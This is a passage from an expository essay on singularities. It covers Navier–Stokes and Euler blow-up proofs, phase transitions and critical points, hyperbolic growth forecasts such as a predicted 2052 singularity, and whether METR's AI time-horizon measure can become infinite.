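Chen and Hou's theorem covers a cylinder that repeats along its length and has an impermeable wall. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) points out that a theorem for a fluid filling all of space answers a different version of the question, because there is no wall to help cause the blow-up. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* (September 2026) answers that version, proving that an unforced flow can blow up when it starts out smooth and moves only within a bounded region.

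### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one would settle it. In A and B, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever if no external force acts on the fluid. A is for unbounded space, and B is for a box that repeats in every direction. In C and D, which cover the same two settings, some combination of a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force leads to a breakdown.

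On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of C and D, along with a version that the proof checker Lean had verified. A dispute over credit followed, which Axios covered in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* applies to every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region. The speed grows without limit as t approaches 1, while the total kinetic energy stays bounded.

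How can the speed diverge if the energy doesn't? The flow is a vortex whose core spirals inwards and stretches into a thinner and thinner thread. Let τ be the time left and h a fixed number between 0 and 0.01. The radius of the core shrinks as τ^(1/2), its height shrinks as τ^(1/2−h), and its speed grows as τ^(−1/2−h). Kinetic energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, so the energy of the core scales as

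τ^(3/2−h) · τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

which goes to zero. When the time left falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times narrower and spins at a little over 100 times the speed, but has only about a hundredth of the energy.

The external force needs care, because a flow that blows up can be made to satisfy the equation by defining the force as whatever term is missing. For most such flows the force also becomes infinite, and the example proves nothing interesting. OpenAI's vortex has this problem in a ring around its core. The proof solves it by adding small pulses, which draw energy from the surrounding flow and carry momentum to where it is missing. After further corrections, the remaining force is smooth through the singular time.

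Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, give their own proof of this blow-up and show that the force can be arbitrarily weak if the fluid is already moving at the start. This makes it hard to see the force as the cause of the singularity.

In *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations*, Zhang (2026) proves that singular flows much like OpenAI's can't exist under certain conditions, and suggests that OpenAI's flow may meet them. Zhang hadn't finished checking whether it does, and doesn't claim a counterexample. Given the Lean verification and Lei and Ren's separate proof, it is more likely that OpenAI's flow violates one of the conditions.

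None of this decides statement A, which allows no force, however weak. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster settled it in November 2026, with heavy use of AI, by proving that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in three dimensions without any force. Lean has verified this proof too. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they first built an approximate solution numerically and then used rigorous error estimates to turn it into an exact one, the same general strategy that Chen and Hou used for the cylinder. The approximate solution is discretely self-similar, meaning that it repeats its shape at a series of ever smaller scales.

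The unforced singularity also differs from OpenAI's in how fast its maximum speed grows. Lei and Ren describe it as Type I, meaning its maximum speed grows no faster than a constant times τ^(−1/2). OpenAI's vortex is Type II because its maximum speed grows slightly faster than that.

### Why the water never moves infinitely fast

All these theorems concern the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real water consists of molecules. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so a singularity means the equations no longer model the fluid correctly. To predict what happens next, a physicist would have to track the individual particles.

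We can roughly estimate how early this happens by ignoring the small number h and setting the unspecified constants in OpenAI's scaling laws to 1. The core of the vortex has a radius of about √(ντ) and a speed of about √(ν/τ), where τ is the time left before the singularity and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. For water, ν is about one millionth of a square metre per second. A microsecond before the singularity, the core has a radius of one micrometre and moves at about 1 metre per second. A tenth of a nanosecond before it, the radius is 10 nanometres, or about 35 water molecules, and the speed is 100 metres per second. By the time the speed reaches that of sound in water, about 1,500 metres per second, the radius is only about two molecules, and it no longer makes sense to treat the water as continuous.

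So the continuum description fails while every speed is still ordinary. The proof of a singularity remains correct. It shows that, under the equations, motion eventually concentrates into regions too small for them to describe, but it doesn't show that water in a pipe or an ocean ever does this. OpenAI's vortex needs a carefully arranged series of pulses, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens if random molecular motion disturbs them.

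### What a forecaster can't borrow

None of these methods carries over easily to growth forecasts, because each starts from a known equation. Hou and Li could test Kerr's blow-up by simulating the same flow on a finer grid and continuing past the predicted blow-up time. Nobody can rerun the history of the world's population or economy at higher resolution, and the only way to see what happens after a predicted date is to wait. Beale, Kato and Majda derived their criterion from the Euler equations, so we can't use it to test a curve whose equation is unknown.

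The proofs also use the equations at every scale, including scales far smaller than an atom. This is legitimate in mathematics because the equations hold by definition, but a growth forecaster has to assume an equation for sizes nobody has observed (section 2). A fitted hyperbola gave Kerr the wrong answer even though Kerr had the exact equation, a powerful computer and a simulation covering 91 percent of the time to the predicted date.

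## In what sense is a singularity a phase transition?

People who call a growth singularity a phase transition are claiming that the growing system itself changes at t*. In theories of phase transitions, infinities mark points where a material really does change, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Infinities in other theories need not mark a change in the real system. For example, the equations for water predict infinite speeds because they leave out molecules, which need not mean that anything special happens to real water.

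### Critical points and their infinities

A phase transition is a change from one kind of behaviour to a qualitatively different one, such as the melting of ice. Physicists describe it with a control parameter, which an experimenter can set, and an order parameter, which shows the change. For a magnet, these are the temperature and the magnetisation. In *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, Kadanoff (2009) distinguishes transitions in which the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils, from continuous ones. Iron has a continuous transition, since its magnetisation shrinks smoothly to zero as the temperature rises to 770 °C. The point at which a continuous transition occurs is called a critical point.

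Near a critical point, some quantities, such as a magnet's response to a weak external field, grow as a power of one over the distance to that point. The power is called a critical exponent. Materials with little in common at the atomic level can have the same exponents, which physicists call universality. For example, the compressibility of carbon dioxide near its liquid–gas critical point and the response of certain magnets both diverge with an exponent of about 1.24.

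Strictly speaking, these infinities can occur only in an infinite system. Kadanoff's argument starts from the sum that statistical mechanics uses to derive a material's properties, which has one term for every possible arrangement of the material's parts. Each term is positive and changes smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of such terms is also smooth, so the properties derived from it cannot jump or diverge, whereas those derived from an infinite sum can. Physicists still disagreed about this in 1937, when Hendrik Kramers, chairing a meeting, put to a vote whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition.

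Kadanoff concludes that phase transitions are in a sense "products of the human imagination". But a gram of iron contains about 10^22 atoms, so the smoothing caused by its finite size is far too slight to notice.

A simple chain shows how this works. Picture a long row of sites, where each pair of neighbours is linked with probability p. Linked sites form clusters. Starting from any site, the cluster extends at least one site to the right with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on. These add up to an average of p/(1 − p) sites on the right. The left side contributes the same, and the site itself counts as one, so the mean cluster size is

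1 + 2p/(1 − p) = (1 + p)/(1 − p)

Close to p = 1, this is nearly 2/(1 − p), which has the same form as the hyperbola C/(t* − t). The control parameter is p, its critical value is 1, and the exponent is 1.

A chain of 50 sites cannot contain a cluster of more than 50. The table compares the infinite chain with two finite ones, averaging over all their sites.

| p | Infinite chain | 5,000 sites | 50 sites |
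|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 195 | 42.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,999 | 1,602 | 49.2 |
| 1 | diverges | 5,000 | 50 |

Each finite chain matches the infinite one until the clusters are no longer small compared with the chain. Its values then fall below those of the infinite chain, an effect called finite-size rounding. This effect allows precise predictions, because a longer chain must follow the divergence further, and physicists routinely test for critical points by comparing systems of several sizes.

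The chain has no phase beyond its critical point at p = 1, since a probability can't exceed 1. On an infinite square grid, the mean cluster size diverges at p = 1/2, and above that value one infinite cluster runs through the grid. So we can't tell from a divergence alone whether a new regime lies beyond it.

### A critical date of 2052

Johansen and Sornette applied these ideas to United Nations estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world economic output over the same period, and six stock indices, including the Dow Jones back to 1790 (reconstructed before 1896). They argue that all these series are heading for a singularity at about the same time, 2052 ± 10, and that it marks an abrupt change of regime.

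They first chose a date and plotted the logarithm of each series against the logarithm of the time left, so that a power law would appear as a straight line. They fixed the date in advance because fitting it by computer gave many solutions with almost equal errors. For population, dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration, so this step supports faster-than-exponential growth but hardly narrows down the date. When they did fit the date by computer, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index.

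They then added a wave to the power law:

p(t) = A + (t* − t)^z · [B + C cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)]

The wave is log-periodic, meaning that each interval between its peaks is shorter than the last by the same factor as t* approaches. Such waves also appear in some models of breaking materials, and Johansen and Sornette take them to be a natural feature of singularities. Adding the wave to the population fit reduced the typical error by almost three quarters and moved the date to 2056. But the formula has seven adjustable numbers and the series has only 18 data points, so the closer fit is less impressive than it sounds. The formula also had a second solution, with a date of 2079.

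To check how stable the date was, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the population data. Seven gave dates from 2043 to 2062, which is where 2052 ± 10 comes from. They set aside the eighth, which ended in 1970, because its results differed too much. The next table shows the five versions that start in the year 0.

| Data up to | Fitted t* | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
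| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| late 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

As the data advanced by 30 years, the predicted date moved 28 years later. If the world had been approaching a fixed singularity, the last column would have fallen from 64 to about 34. Instead it stayed near 60, which suggests that population was already departing from the curve and that the fit was shifting to match the newer data.

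Fitting the Dow required a longer formula with nine adjustable numbers. Five fits met Johansen and Sornette's requirements for plausible values, and they put the singularity in 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The errors of the first two differ by less than a hundredth of one percent, and the third fit's error is only 0.3 percent larger. Johansen and Sornette prefer 2053, which has the smallest error and the most reasonable values, and they stress how close it is to the 2056 they found for population. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the data had clearly favoured 2053 over the other dates.

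They extrapolated this fit to a Dow of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, while warning that the curve becomes unreliable closer to the singularity. Growth of only about 6.5 percent a year from 11,000 in 2000 reaches the first range, so an ordinary exponential would have predicted it too. The Dow first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, by which time the fitted curve had risen well past that level toward 100,000.

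There is a good theoretical reason to expect a shared date, if there is a singularity at all. Suppose technology A and capital K feed each other:

dA/dt = bA^m K^n

while capital grows in proportion to economic output, which doubles when both A and K double. If K were fixed, A would diverge only for m above 1. With both growing, Johansen and Sornette show that m + n above 1 is enough. With m = 0.7 and n = 0.5, for example, neither technology nor capital could produce a singularity alone, but together they diverge, and they do so on the same date. Population can join the loop in the same way.

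The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent in 1970 and has fallen since. Johansen and Sornette interpret this peak as the rounding of the singularity. They compare it to a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster as it settles. In the idealised theory the coin completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but in practice air and friction stop it abruptly just before that point. The peak came about 80 years before 2052, a gap equal to 4 percent of the two thousand years of data, and they conclude that humanity has already entered the transition.

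### How far the analogy holds

An experimenter can hold a magnet's temperature just below the critical value for a week and then lower it again, but nobody can hold or reverse time. The analogy can still be defended when time stands in for a control parameter that changes steadily, as it often does. If an engineer adds weight to a cable at a constant rate, the time left before it snaps is proportional to the weight still to be added. This works for the cable because we know that the load determines when it snaps. Johansen and Sornette don't identify such a parameter for the world as a whole. The obvious candidates in their models, such as technology and capital, are themselves among the quantities that diverge.

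The theory that Kadanoff describes is also about systems in equilibrium, and a growing economy is not in equilibrium. The theory therefore can't simply be applied to an economy, and any critical behaviour has to follow from a model of the particular process. An economy could still have a critical point, since physicists also study critical points far from equilibrium, such as those in avalanches and epidemics, and the chain of links has no temperature at all. One sign of critical behaviour, which Kadanoff (2011) describes in *Relating Theories via Renormalization*, is that fluctuations become correlated over longer and longer distances. Johansen and Sornette's totals for the whole world can't show whether this happens between regions.

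Shared critical exponents would be much stronger evidence, but the fitted exponents differ. For population, Johansen and Sornette find an exponent of −1.9 without the wave and about −1.4 with it. For the stock indices they find values around −1, but these describe the logarithm of the index. A quantity whose logarithm grows as 1/(t* − t) follows the equation dA/dt = A(log A)² from section 2, and rises far more steeply than a hyperbola. The preferred fit for the Dow has a positive exponent of 0.39, so the index stays finite, at about 80 billion points in 2053, and only its rate of increase diverges.

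*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) makes the best case for a common exponent. It analyses two lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation, compiled separately by other researchers. In both lists, the rate at which milestones occur follows a hyperbola, with exponents of 1.003 and 1.01 and singularities in 2029 and 2027. The classic fit to world population has an exponent of 0.99 and a singularity in 2027.

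These numbers are very close, but Korotayev admits to many complaints about how the compilers chose and dated their milestones, and attributes much of the agreement between the dates to coincidence. Bellina and colleagues add that the curves describe different things. In their models, the population diverges because growth depends on pairs of people, while milestones arise from combinations of all earlier milestones. The rate of milestones follows the hyperbola, but their total number grows only logarithmically. Different mechanisms can share exponents in physics too, so this difference doesn't refute the analogy. But any process with r = 2 has an exponent of 1, so finding that exponent twice is weak evidence of a deeper connection.

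The rounding argument has a similar weakness. In the chain, the number of sites determines where the rounding begins, so we can test the explanation with a longer chain. There is only one world population, and Johansen and Sornette don't derive the 1970 date of the peak from any limit on its size. The 4 percent figure also depends on where the data start. If the record began in the year 1000, the same 80 years would be nearly 8 percent of it.

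Their prediction is also hard to falsify. The futures they consider include a severe recession, a world divided between rich fortresses and everyone else, a smooth transition to an ecological economy, a society that values knowledge over goods, and the colonisation of other planets. Faster growth would fit an approaching singularity, and slower growth would fit the start of its rounding. They do claim more specifically that the end of the present era is irreversible and that no innovation of the familiar kind can prevent it. A world still growing in the old way in 2080, thanks to ordinary new technology, would contradict this.

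Kendiukhov argues that a vertical asymptote is a convenient way to model a change of regime, and that it can be used to predict when the change will come even if nothing becomes infinite. But in Kendiukhov's own model, the regime changes when AI takes over from its human engineers, 2.2 years before the asymptote, so t* is too late as an estimate of when the change happens.

Korotayev draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same curves, treating the singularity as a sign that acceleration is ending. Population stopped following its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s, decades before the predicted date, and Korotayev expects technological development to slow down as well. Bellina and colleagues reject both ways of using the date, for the reason given in section 1. They also warn about apparent successes, such as a fit to economic data that put a singularity in 2005, close to the financial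 crisis of 2008. They regard that match as a coincidence.

The modest reading from section 1 still holds, since the population curve had to stop fitting the data before t* and did. The evidence for an event in or around 2052 is much weaker.

### A transition between kinds of growth

These models do have a phase transition in a stricter sense, but not at t*. If we treat r as the control parameter in the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the behaviour changes qualitatively at the critical value r = 1, and the date of the singularity diverges there. Section 1 gave this date as t* = 1/((r − 1)g), which is inversely proportional to r − 1, the distance to the critical point, just as in the chain.

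Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, map such a boundary for inventions. In their model, each new invention combines k earlier ones, and a number γ determines how quickly old inventions fall out of use. When usefulness declines as a power of age, measured by how many inventions have appeared since, the total N grows as

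dN/dt = μN^(k(1−γ))

A singularity occurs when the exponent k(1 − γ) is above 1. If inventions combine in pairs (k = 2), the critical value of γ is therefore 1/2. With γ = 0.4 the exponent is 1.2 and N diverges in finite time, while with γ = 0.6 it is 0.8 and N doesn't.

The result changes if old inventions fade exponentially, so that very old ones drop out almost completely. For pairs, the equation becomes

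dN/dt = μ(1 − e^(−γN))²

While N is small, the right-hand side is close to μγ²N², so N follows a hyperbola with r = 2. Once N is large, the bracket is nearly 1 and N grows linearly. Solé and colleagues describe a "black hole" of obsolete inventions that expands as fast as the frontier does, so the number of inventions available to combine stays constant.

Their numerical example starts with 5,000 inventions, and extrapolating its early growth gives a hyperbola that diverges at time 250. At time 125, the hyperbola gives 10,000 inventions and the true solution of the equation gives 9,865, a difference of 1.4 percent. At time 250, the true number is about 144,000, and by time 270 it is about 2 million and rising steadily by nearly 200,000 per unit of time. The early data fit a singular curve very well, even though the model is in the phase that has no singularity.

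### The latest date at which the model can fail

Dividing the slope of the hyperbola C/(t* − t) by its height gives its growth rate, 1/(t* − t). One year before t*, it grows at 100 percent a year, and a tenth of a year before t*, at 1,000 percent a year. If some limit keeps the growth rate from exceeding g, the model must fail at least 1/g before t*.

For other exponents r, the growth rate is 1/((r − 1)(t* − t)). If the growth rate cannot exceed g, the model must fail at least 1/((r − 1)g) before t*. With a limit of 100 percent a year, it must fail at least one year before t* if r = 2, and at least ten years before t* if r = 1.1.

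For example, Kenya's population, one of the fastest-growing national populations of the twentieth century, grew by just under 4 percent a year around 1980. If world population can't grow faster than 4 percent a year, a hyperbola that diverges in November 2026 has to fail by late 2001. Johansen and Sornette's curve, which has an exponent of about −1.4 and diverges in 2052, has to fail by 2017. Anyone could have calculated these dates in advance without knowing why growth would slow.

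The result is only an upper bound on how long the model can hold. Population left the 2026 hyperbola about three decades before that bound. The calculation also needs a limit from outside the fitted curve. Nobody has a reliable figure for technologies, and with a generous limit the model could hold almost until t*. For instance, if a measure of AI capability could double as often as once a month, a hyperbola could describe it until about six weeks before the singularity.

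Ord points out that a hyperbola may fit for only a short period yet cover a huge range of capabilities. Suppose a quantity now grows at 10 percent a year and its growth rate can't exceed 100 percent. If r is 2, the growth rate reaches that limit in year 9, after the quantity has grown tenfold. If r is 1.1, it reaches the limit in year 90, after the quantity has grown by a factor of ten billion.

### What can come next

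The hyperbola from section 1 starts at 1 and diverges in year 10. If it holds exactly until A reaches 100, A gets there in year 9.9, when it is growing by 1,000 units, or 1,000 percent, a year. The next table shows what would then happen to A under different limits.

| What happens at A = 100 | Growth afterwards | A in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| A hits a ceiling | none | 100 |
| The yearly increase stops rising | straight line | 1,200 |
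| The growth rate stops rising | exponential | 6 million |
| The system breaks down | negative | below 100 |

All four histories have the same data up to year 9.9, so a fit to those data gives the same t* with the same accuracy in each case. The fitted equation leaves out whatever determines which history follows.

Real limits usually act gradually, so their effects can appear earlier. For example, multiplying the growth equation by (1 − A/K) produces a ceiling at K. When A is a tenth of K, growth is 10 percent slower than the hyperbola predicts, which careful measurements might detect. But with K = 1,000 in the same example, A doesn't reach a tenth of K until around year 9.9. A slight shortfall would also look much the same whether it came from a ceiling or from a limit on the growth rate.

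Knowing the mechanism helps more. The minimum generation time from section 2, for example, would suggest that growth first becomes a faster exponential and later reaches a ceiling. Ord adds that the ceiling for AI need not be the highest intelligence that physics allows. The best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of that, and so may a system that lacks data for certain skills. Growth could therefore level off at very different heights after the same initial acceleration.

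Growth might also continue through a series of resets. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues developed this idea in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), from data on cities in the United States, China and Europe. In these data, many properties of a city vary as a power β of its population N. For petrol stations in the United States, β is 0.77, so a city twice as large has only about 1.7 times as many. For new patents, β is 1.27, so the larger city has about 2.4 times as many. Wages and economic output also have exponents above 1.

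They then assumed that a city spends its resources on maintaining its present inhabitants and adding new ones. If its resources are Y₀N^β, each inhabitant costs R per unit of time to maintain, and each new one costs E to add, then

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

With β below 1, maintenance eventually uses up all the resources and the population levels off in an S-curve. With β above 1, a city grows faster than exponentially towards a singularity if it starts above the size at which resources just cover maintenance, and shrinks if it starts below that size.

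Bettencourt and colleagues argue that, because resources are finite, growth can continue only if a major innovation changes the conditions before t*. The city then starts on a new curve with a later singularity, and needs another innovation before reaching it. The time available for each cycle shrinks roughly as 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population. With β = 1.2, the cycles become half as long when the population becomes 32 times larger.

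This contradicts Johansen and Sornette, who hold that innovation drives the acceleration and so can't postpone the singularity. The disagreement is about whether innovations such as steam power and vaccines are part of the ordinary feedback between people and ideas. If they are, the fitted curve already includes them, but if they are interruptions from outside, each one starts a new curve. A smooth series of population totals fits either account.

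Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, ask whether a civilisation could keep making such resets forever. They say that it could in theory for β between 1 and 2, because the cycle times add up to infinity, and that there is a final date only if β is above 2. This holds if each cycle adds the same number of people, but if the population doubles in each cycle, the cycle times have a finite sum for any β above 1. With β = 1.2 and a first cycle of 100 years, infinitely many cycles would fit into about 770 years. The resets would then postpone the singularity without removing it. However, if innovations have some minimum duration, Ord's condition on generation times fails and growth has to leave this path.

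Wong and Bartlett expect collapse when the time between required innovations becomes shorter than the time a civilisation needs to produce one. They call this "asymptotic burnout", and suggest that a civilisation that sees it coming could choose to stop growing instead. Their argument assumes that a world connected by the internet behaves like one enormous city, though nobody has measured whether it does. They also note that few modern cities have perished completely, even after severe disasters.

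It is also uncertain whether comparisons between cities can predict how they will grow. *Scaling trajectories of cities* tests this with Swedish wage data and finds that wages rise more with population as a single city grows than they do between smaller and larger cities. The study finds faster-than-proportional growth in all of Sweden's urban areas, but the result is not robust for those with fewer than 75,000 inhabitants. An exponent measured across cities in one year is therefore an unreliable guide to β in the growth equation and to the timing of any predicted reset or collapse.

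## Can a measure reach infinity without anything becoming infinite?

Some measures, unlike a population or the speed of a fluid, can reach infinity because the infinite value describes an ordinary situation. The time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, may be one of them.

### Singularities that belong to the measure

Physicists met this problem in black holes. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of the space and time around one. In its usual modern form, it contains the factor

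1/(1 − R/r)

where r measures distance from the centre and R is the radius of the event horizon, the surface from inside which nothing can escape. At r = R the factor is infinite, and by a distant observer's clock, a falling traveller never reaches the surface.

As Ord recounts, physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates Schwarzschild had chosen. The traveller crosses the event horizon after a finite time by their own watch. At the event horizon of the black hole in the middle of our galaxy, the pull of gravity on the traveller's head and feet would differ by only about a ten-thousandth of normal Earth gravity. This difference grows as 1/r³ nearer the centre and becomes infinite at r = 0 in any coordinates. The infinity at the event horizon is a coordinate singularity, and the one at the centre is an essential singularity.

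The machine from section 1 that becomes perfectly reliable is a simpler example. Suppose it fails at 10 percent of its tasks at first, and engineers reduce this failure rate by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure, a version of the mean time between failures, is one divided by the failure rate. It starts at 10, reaches 100 after nine months and becomes infinite after ten, following an exact hyperbola with r = 2. Over the same ten months, the success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent.

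### Which changes of scale remove a singularity

Taking logarithms doesn't remove a singularity, but it makes the divergence very hard to see. If A = 10/(10 − t), with t in years, its natural logarithm B obeys dB/dt = 0.1e^B and also diverges at t = 10. One second before then, A has passed 300 million, but B is still below 20.

Ord calls two measures "similar" if either one growing without bound implies that the other does too. Similar measures diverge on the same date or not at all. One can still grow exponentially while the other grows linearly, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. In Ord's example, computer chess players have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, but Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

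Mapping an infinite scale onto a finite one removes the singularity. For the same hyperbola, the quantity 1 − 1/A equals t/10, which rises steadily to 1 in year 10. Changing the measure can also create a singularity. For example, one divided by a train's distance from the station goes to infinity as the train arrives.

Any quantity can be put on a bounded scale, so the existence of such a scale can't show that a singularity is harmless. If N is a population, N/(N + 1) never exceeds 1, but an infinite population would still need infinite food. We have to ask whether anything that matters independently of the scale becomes infinite. For a black hole, we can check whether the forces on a traveller do. For AI there is no agreed equivalent, and Ord points out that even a complete ranking of AI systems by intelligence wouldn't determine what numbers to assign to them.

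The right scale may also depend on the user. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares how two software engineers would measure the same AI. One has to check its code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each batch, so the best possible score is 100 percent. The other wants to hand over the longest task it can complete with a tolerable error rate, and that length has no upper limit.

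### How METR computes the time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure of the second kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. They used estimates for the remaining tasks. The lengths ranged from a second to 30 hours. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve for each agent relating success to task length.

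If p is the probability of success on a task of length t, the curve is

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

At t = h the odds are even, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI spends working on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together does not make a long one, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

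### An infinite horizon

The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the fitted success curve falls to 50 percent. If an AI succeeds more than half the time at every length, the curve never falls that far, and the horizon is infinite by definition. Kwa and colleagues note that a future artificial general intelligence "could technically have an infinite time horizon".

The table shows that this could happen without a dramatic change. It applies METR's formula to a hypothetical AI that completes 90 percent of one-minute tasks, and varies only the slope.

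| Slope β | Success at 1 hour | Success at 40 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.4% | 9 minutes |
| 0.5 | 54% | 16% | 81 minutes |
| 0.25 | 76% | 56% | 109 hours |
| 0.1 | 86% | 81% | 58 million hours |
| 0 | 90% | 90% | infinite |

Between the last two rows, success on a 40-hour task rises from 81 to 90 percent, while the horizon goes from 58 million hours to infinity. The infinite horizon is a coordinate singularity, since every success rate stays finite and changes smoothly.

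The AI in the last row still fails one task in ten. Its 80 percent horizon is also infinite, but its 95 percent horizon is zero because it doesn't reach 95 percent success at any length. METR similarly notes that if a few faulty tasks kept every model's score below 98 percent, the estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero for all of them. Ord writes that an infinite METR horizon would mean perfect reliability on this kind of task. That is true if h grows while the slope stays fixed, but by definition a horizon can be infinite with much lower reliability.

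An AI with an infinite horizon on sufficiently long and realistic tasks would be extremely important, because it could take on projects that occupy an expert for years, at the stated success rate. But it might still be poor at other things. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and in January 2026 it estimated one leading model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Ord adds that the AI could lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and that another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Any two systems with infinite horizons would get the same score, even if they differed in these ways.

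The measure also does not capture speed. A real singularity in a feedback loop requires rapidly falling generation times (section 2), and Ord thinks an infinite horizon is unlikely to bring them. He concludes that METR horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting an intelligence explosion.

Nobody could observe an infinite horizon directly, because a benchmark contains a finite number of tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time.

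### Does the horizon have to become infinite?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that METR's measure of task length can reach infinity without anything becoming infinite. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group reasons that AI will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, so the trend in task length "should eventually shoot to infinity". The group's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* says that this depends on how task length is defined. If length measured intrinsic difficulty, there might always be tasks too hard for any AI. But METR measures length by how long a task takes humans, so an AI only has to manage whatever humans can.

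Outperforming humans isn't quite enough, though. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with the group's Eli Lifland, host Daniel Filan points out that METR's times come from people who succeeded. Suppose only one programmer in 10,000 can solve a certain type of problem, and that programmer takes an hour. An AI that solves 30 percent of such problems is better than almost every programmer, but its success rate on these one-hour tasks is still below 50 percent.

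The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* considers how a very capable AI's success rate might change as tasks get longer. It could rise, fall but level off above the required rate, or eventually fall below that rate. The horizon is infinite in the first two cases and finite in the third, which the response describes as less likely but possible.

One of its arguments is based on a hypothetical human coder sped up 100 times. Suppose a coder has a 2 percent chance of finishing a task in the normal time. A sped-up coder who can make 100 independent attempts in that time and recognise a success has an 87 percent chance. This argument works well for software with a reliable test, but it is less convincing for a year-long project, where success may be hard to recognise and every attempt may share the same mistaken assumption.

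In a simple model of errors, however, the achievable answer length stays finite as long as computing power does. Fogelson and colleagues treat an answer as a series of T tokens (short pieces of text), each with an independent chance of error. The whole answer is correct with probability e^(−LT), where L is the part of the language model's prediction error that training can remove. The achievable length is the T at which this probability falls to 50 percent, which is 0.69/L. It becomes infinite only when L is zero. L falls as a power of the computing power used in training, so reaching zero would take infinite computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, the achievable length also grows exponentially, without a singularity.

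This model's weakness is that it assumes one error ruins the whole answer, when agents can notice and fix mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed attempts, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. So the disagreement is about whether some errors will always escape correction, and whether they add up as tasks get longer.

### Must growth already be accelerating?

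If the horizon becomes infinite on some finite date, it must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then, because exponential growth stays finite on every finite date. But it need not be growing faster than exponentially yet.

Consider a horizon, in hours, of

2^(t/4) + 1/(100 − t)

where t is in months. It diverges in month 100. The first term doubles every four months and reaches 34 million hours by then, and the second doesn't catch up with it until less than a tenth of a second before the end. Anyone measuring this horizon would see an ordinary exponential almost all the way. The formula is contrived, but it shows that the infinite endpoint alone doesn't determine the shape of the curve before it.

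The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, but doesn't expect such a sudden change. In his AXRP interview, Lifland says he expects the slope β to flatten as AI gets better at long tasks. The table shows that halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the horizon by 9, and halving it again multiplies it by 81. A falling β would therefore be good evidence for the theory, but Lifland says the flattening may not have begun.

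Solomonoff's series of ever faster doublings, described in section 1, rests on a stronger kind of argument, which starts from a feedback mechanism and derives the singularity from the equations. The argument from infinite horizons instead assumes that an AI better than humans at every task length will exist after a finite amount of progress, and infers that the curve must bend upwards to meet it. The curve is therefore not independent evidence that such an AI is coming, and the argument doesn't supply a date. The AI Futures Project treats this upward bend as separate from any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

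The group also argues that later doublings should be easier because long projects depend heavily on general skills such as planning, breaking a problem into parts and correcting mistakes. An AI that can complete a 1,000-year task already has most of what it needs for a 2,000-year one, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialised knowledge. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it for tasks that long.

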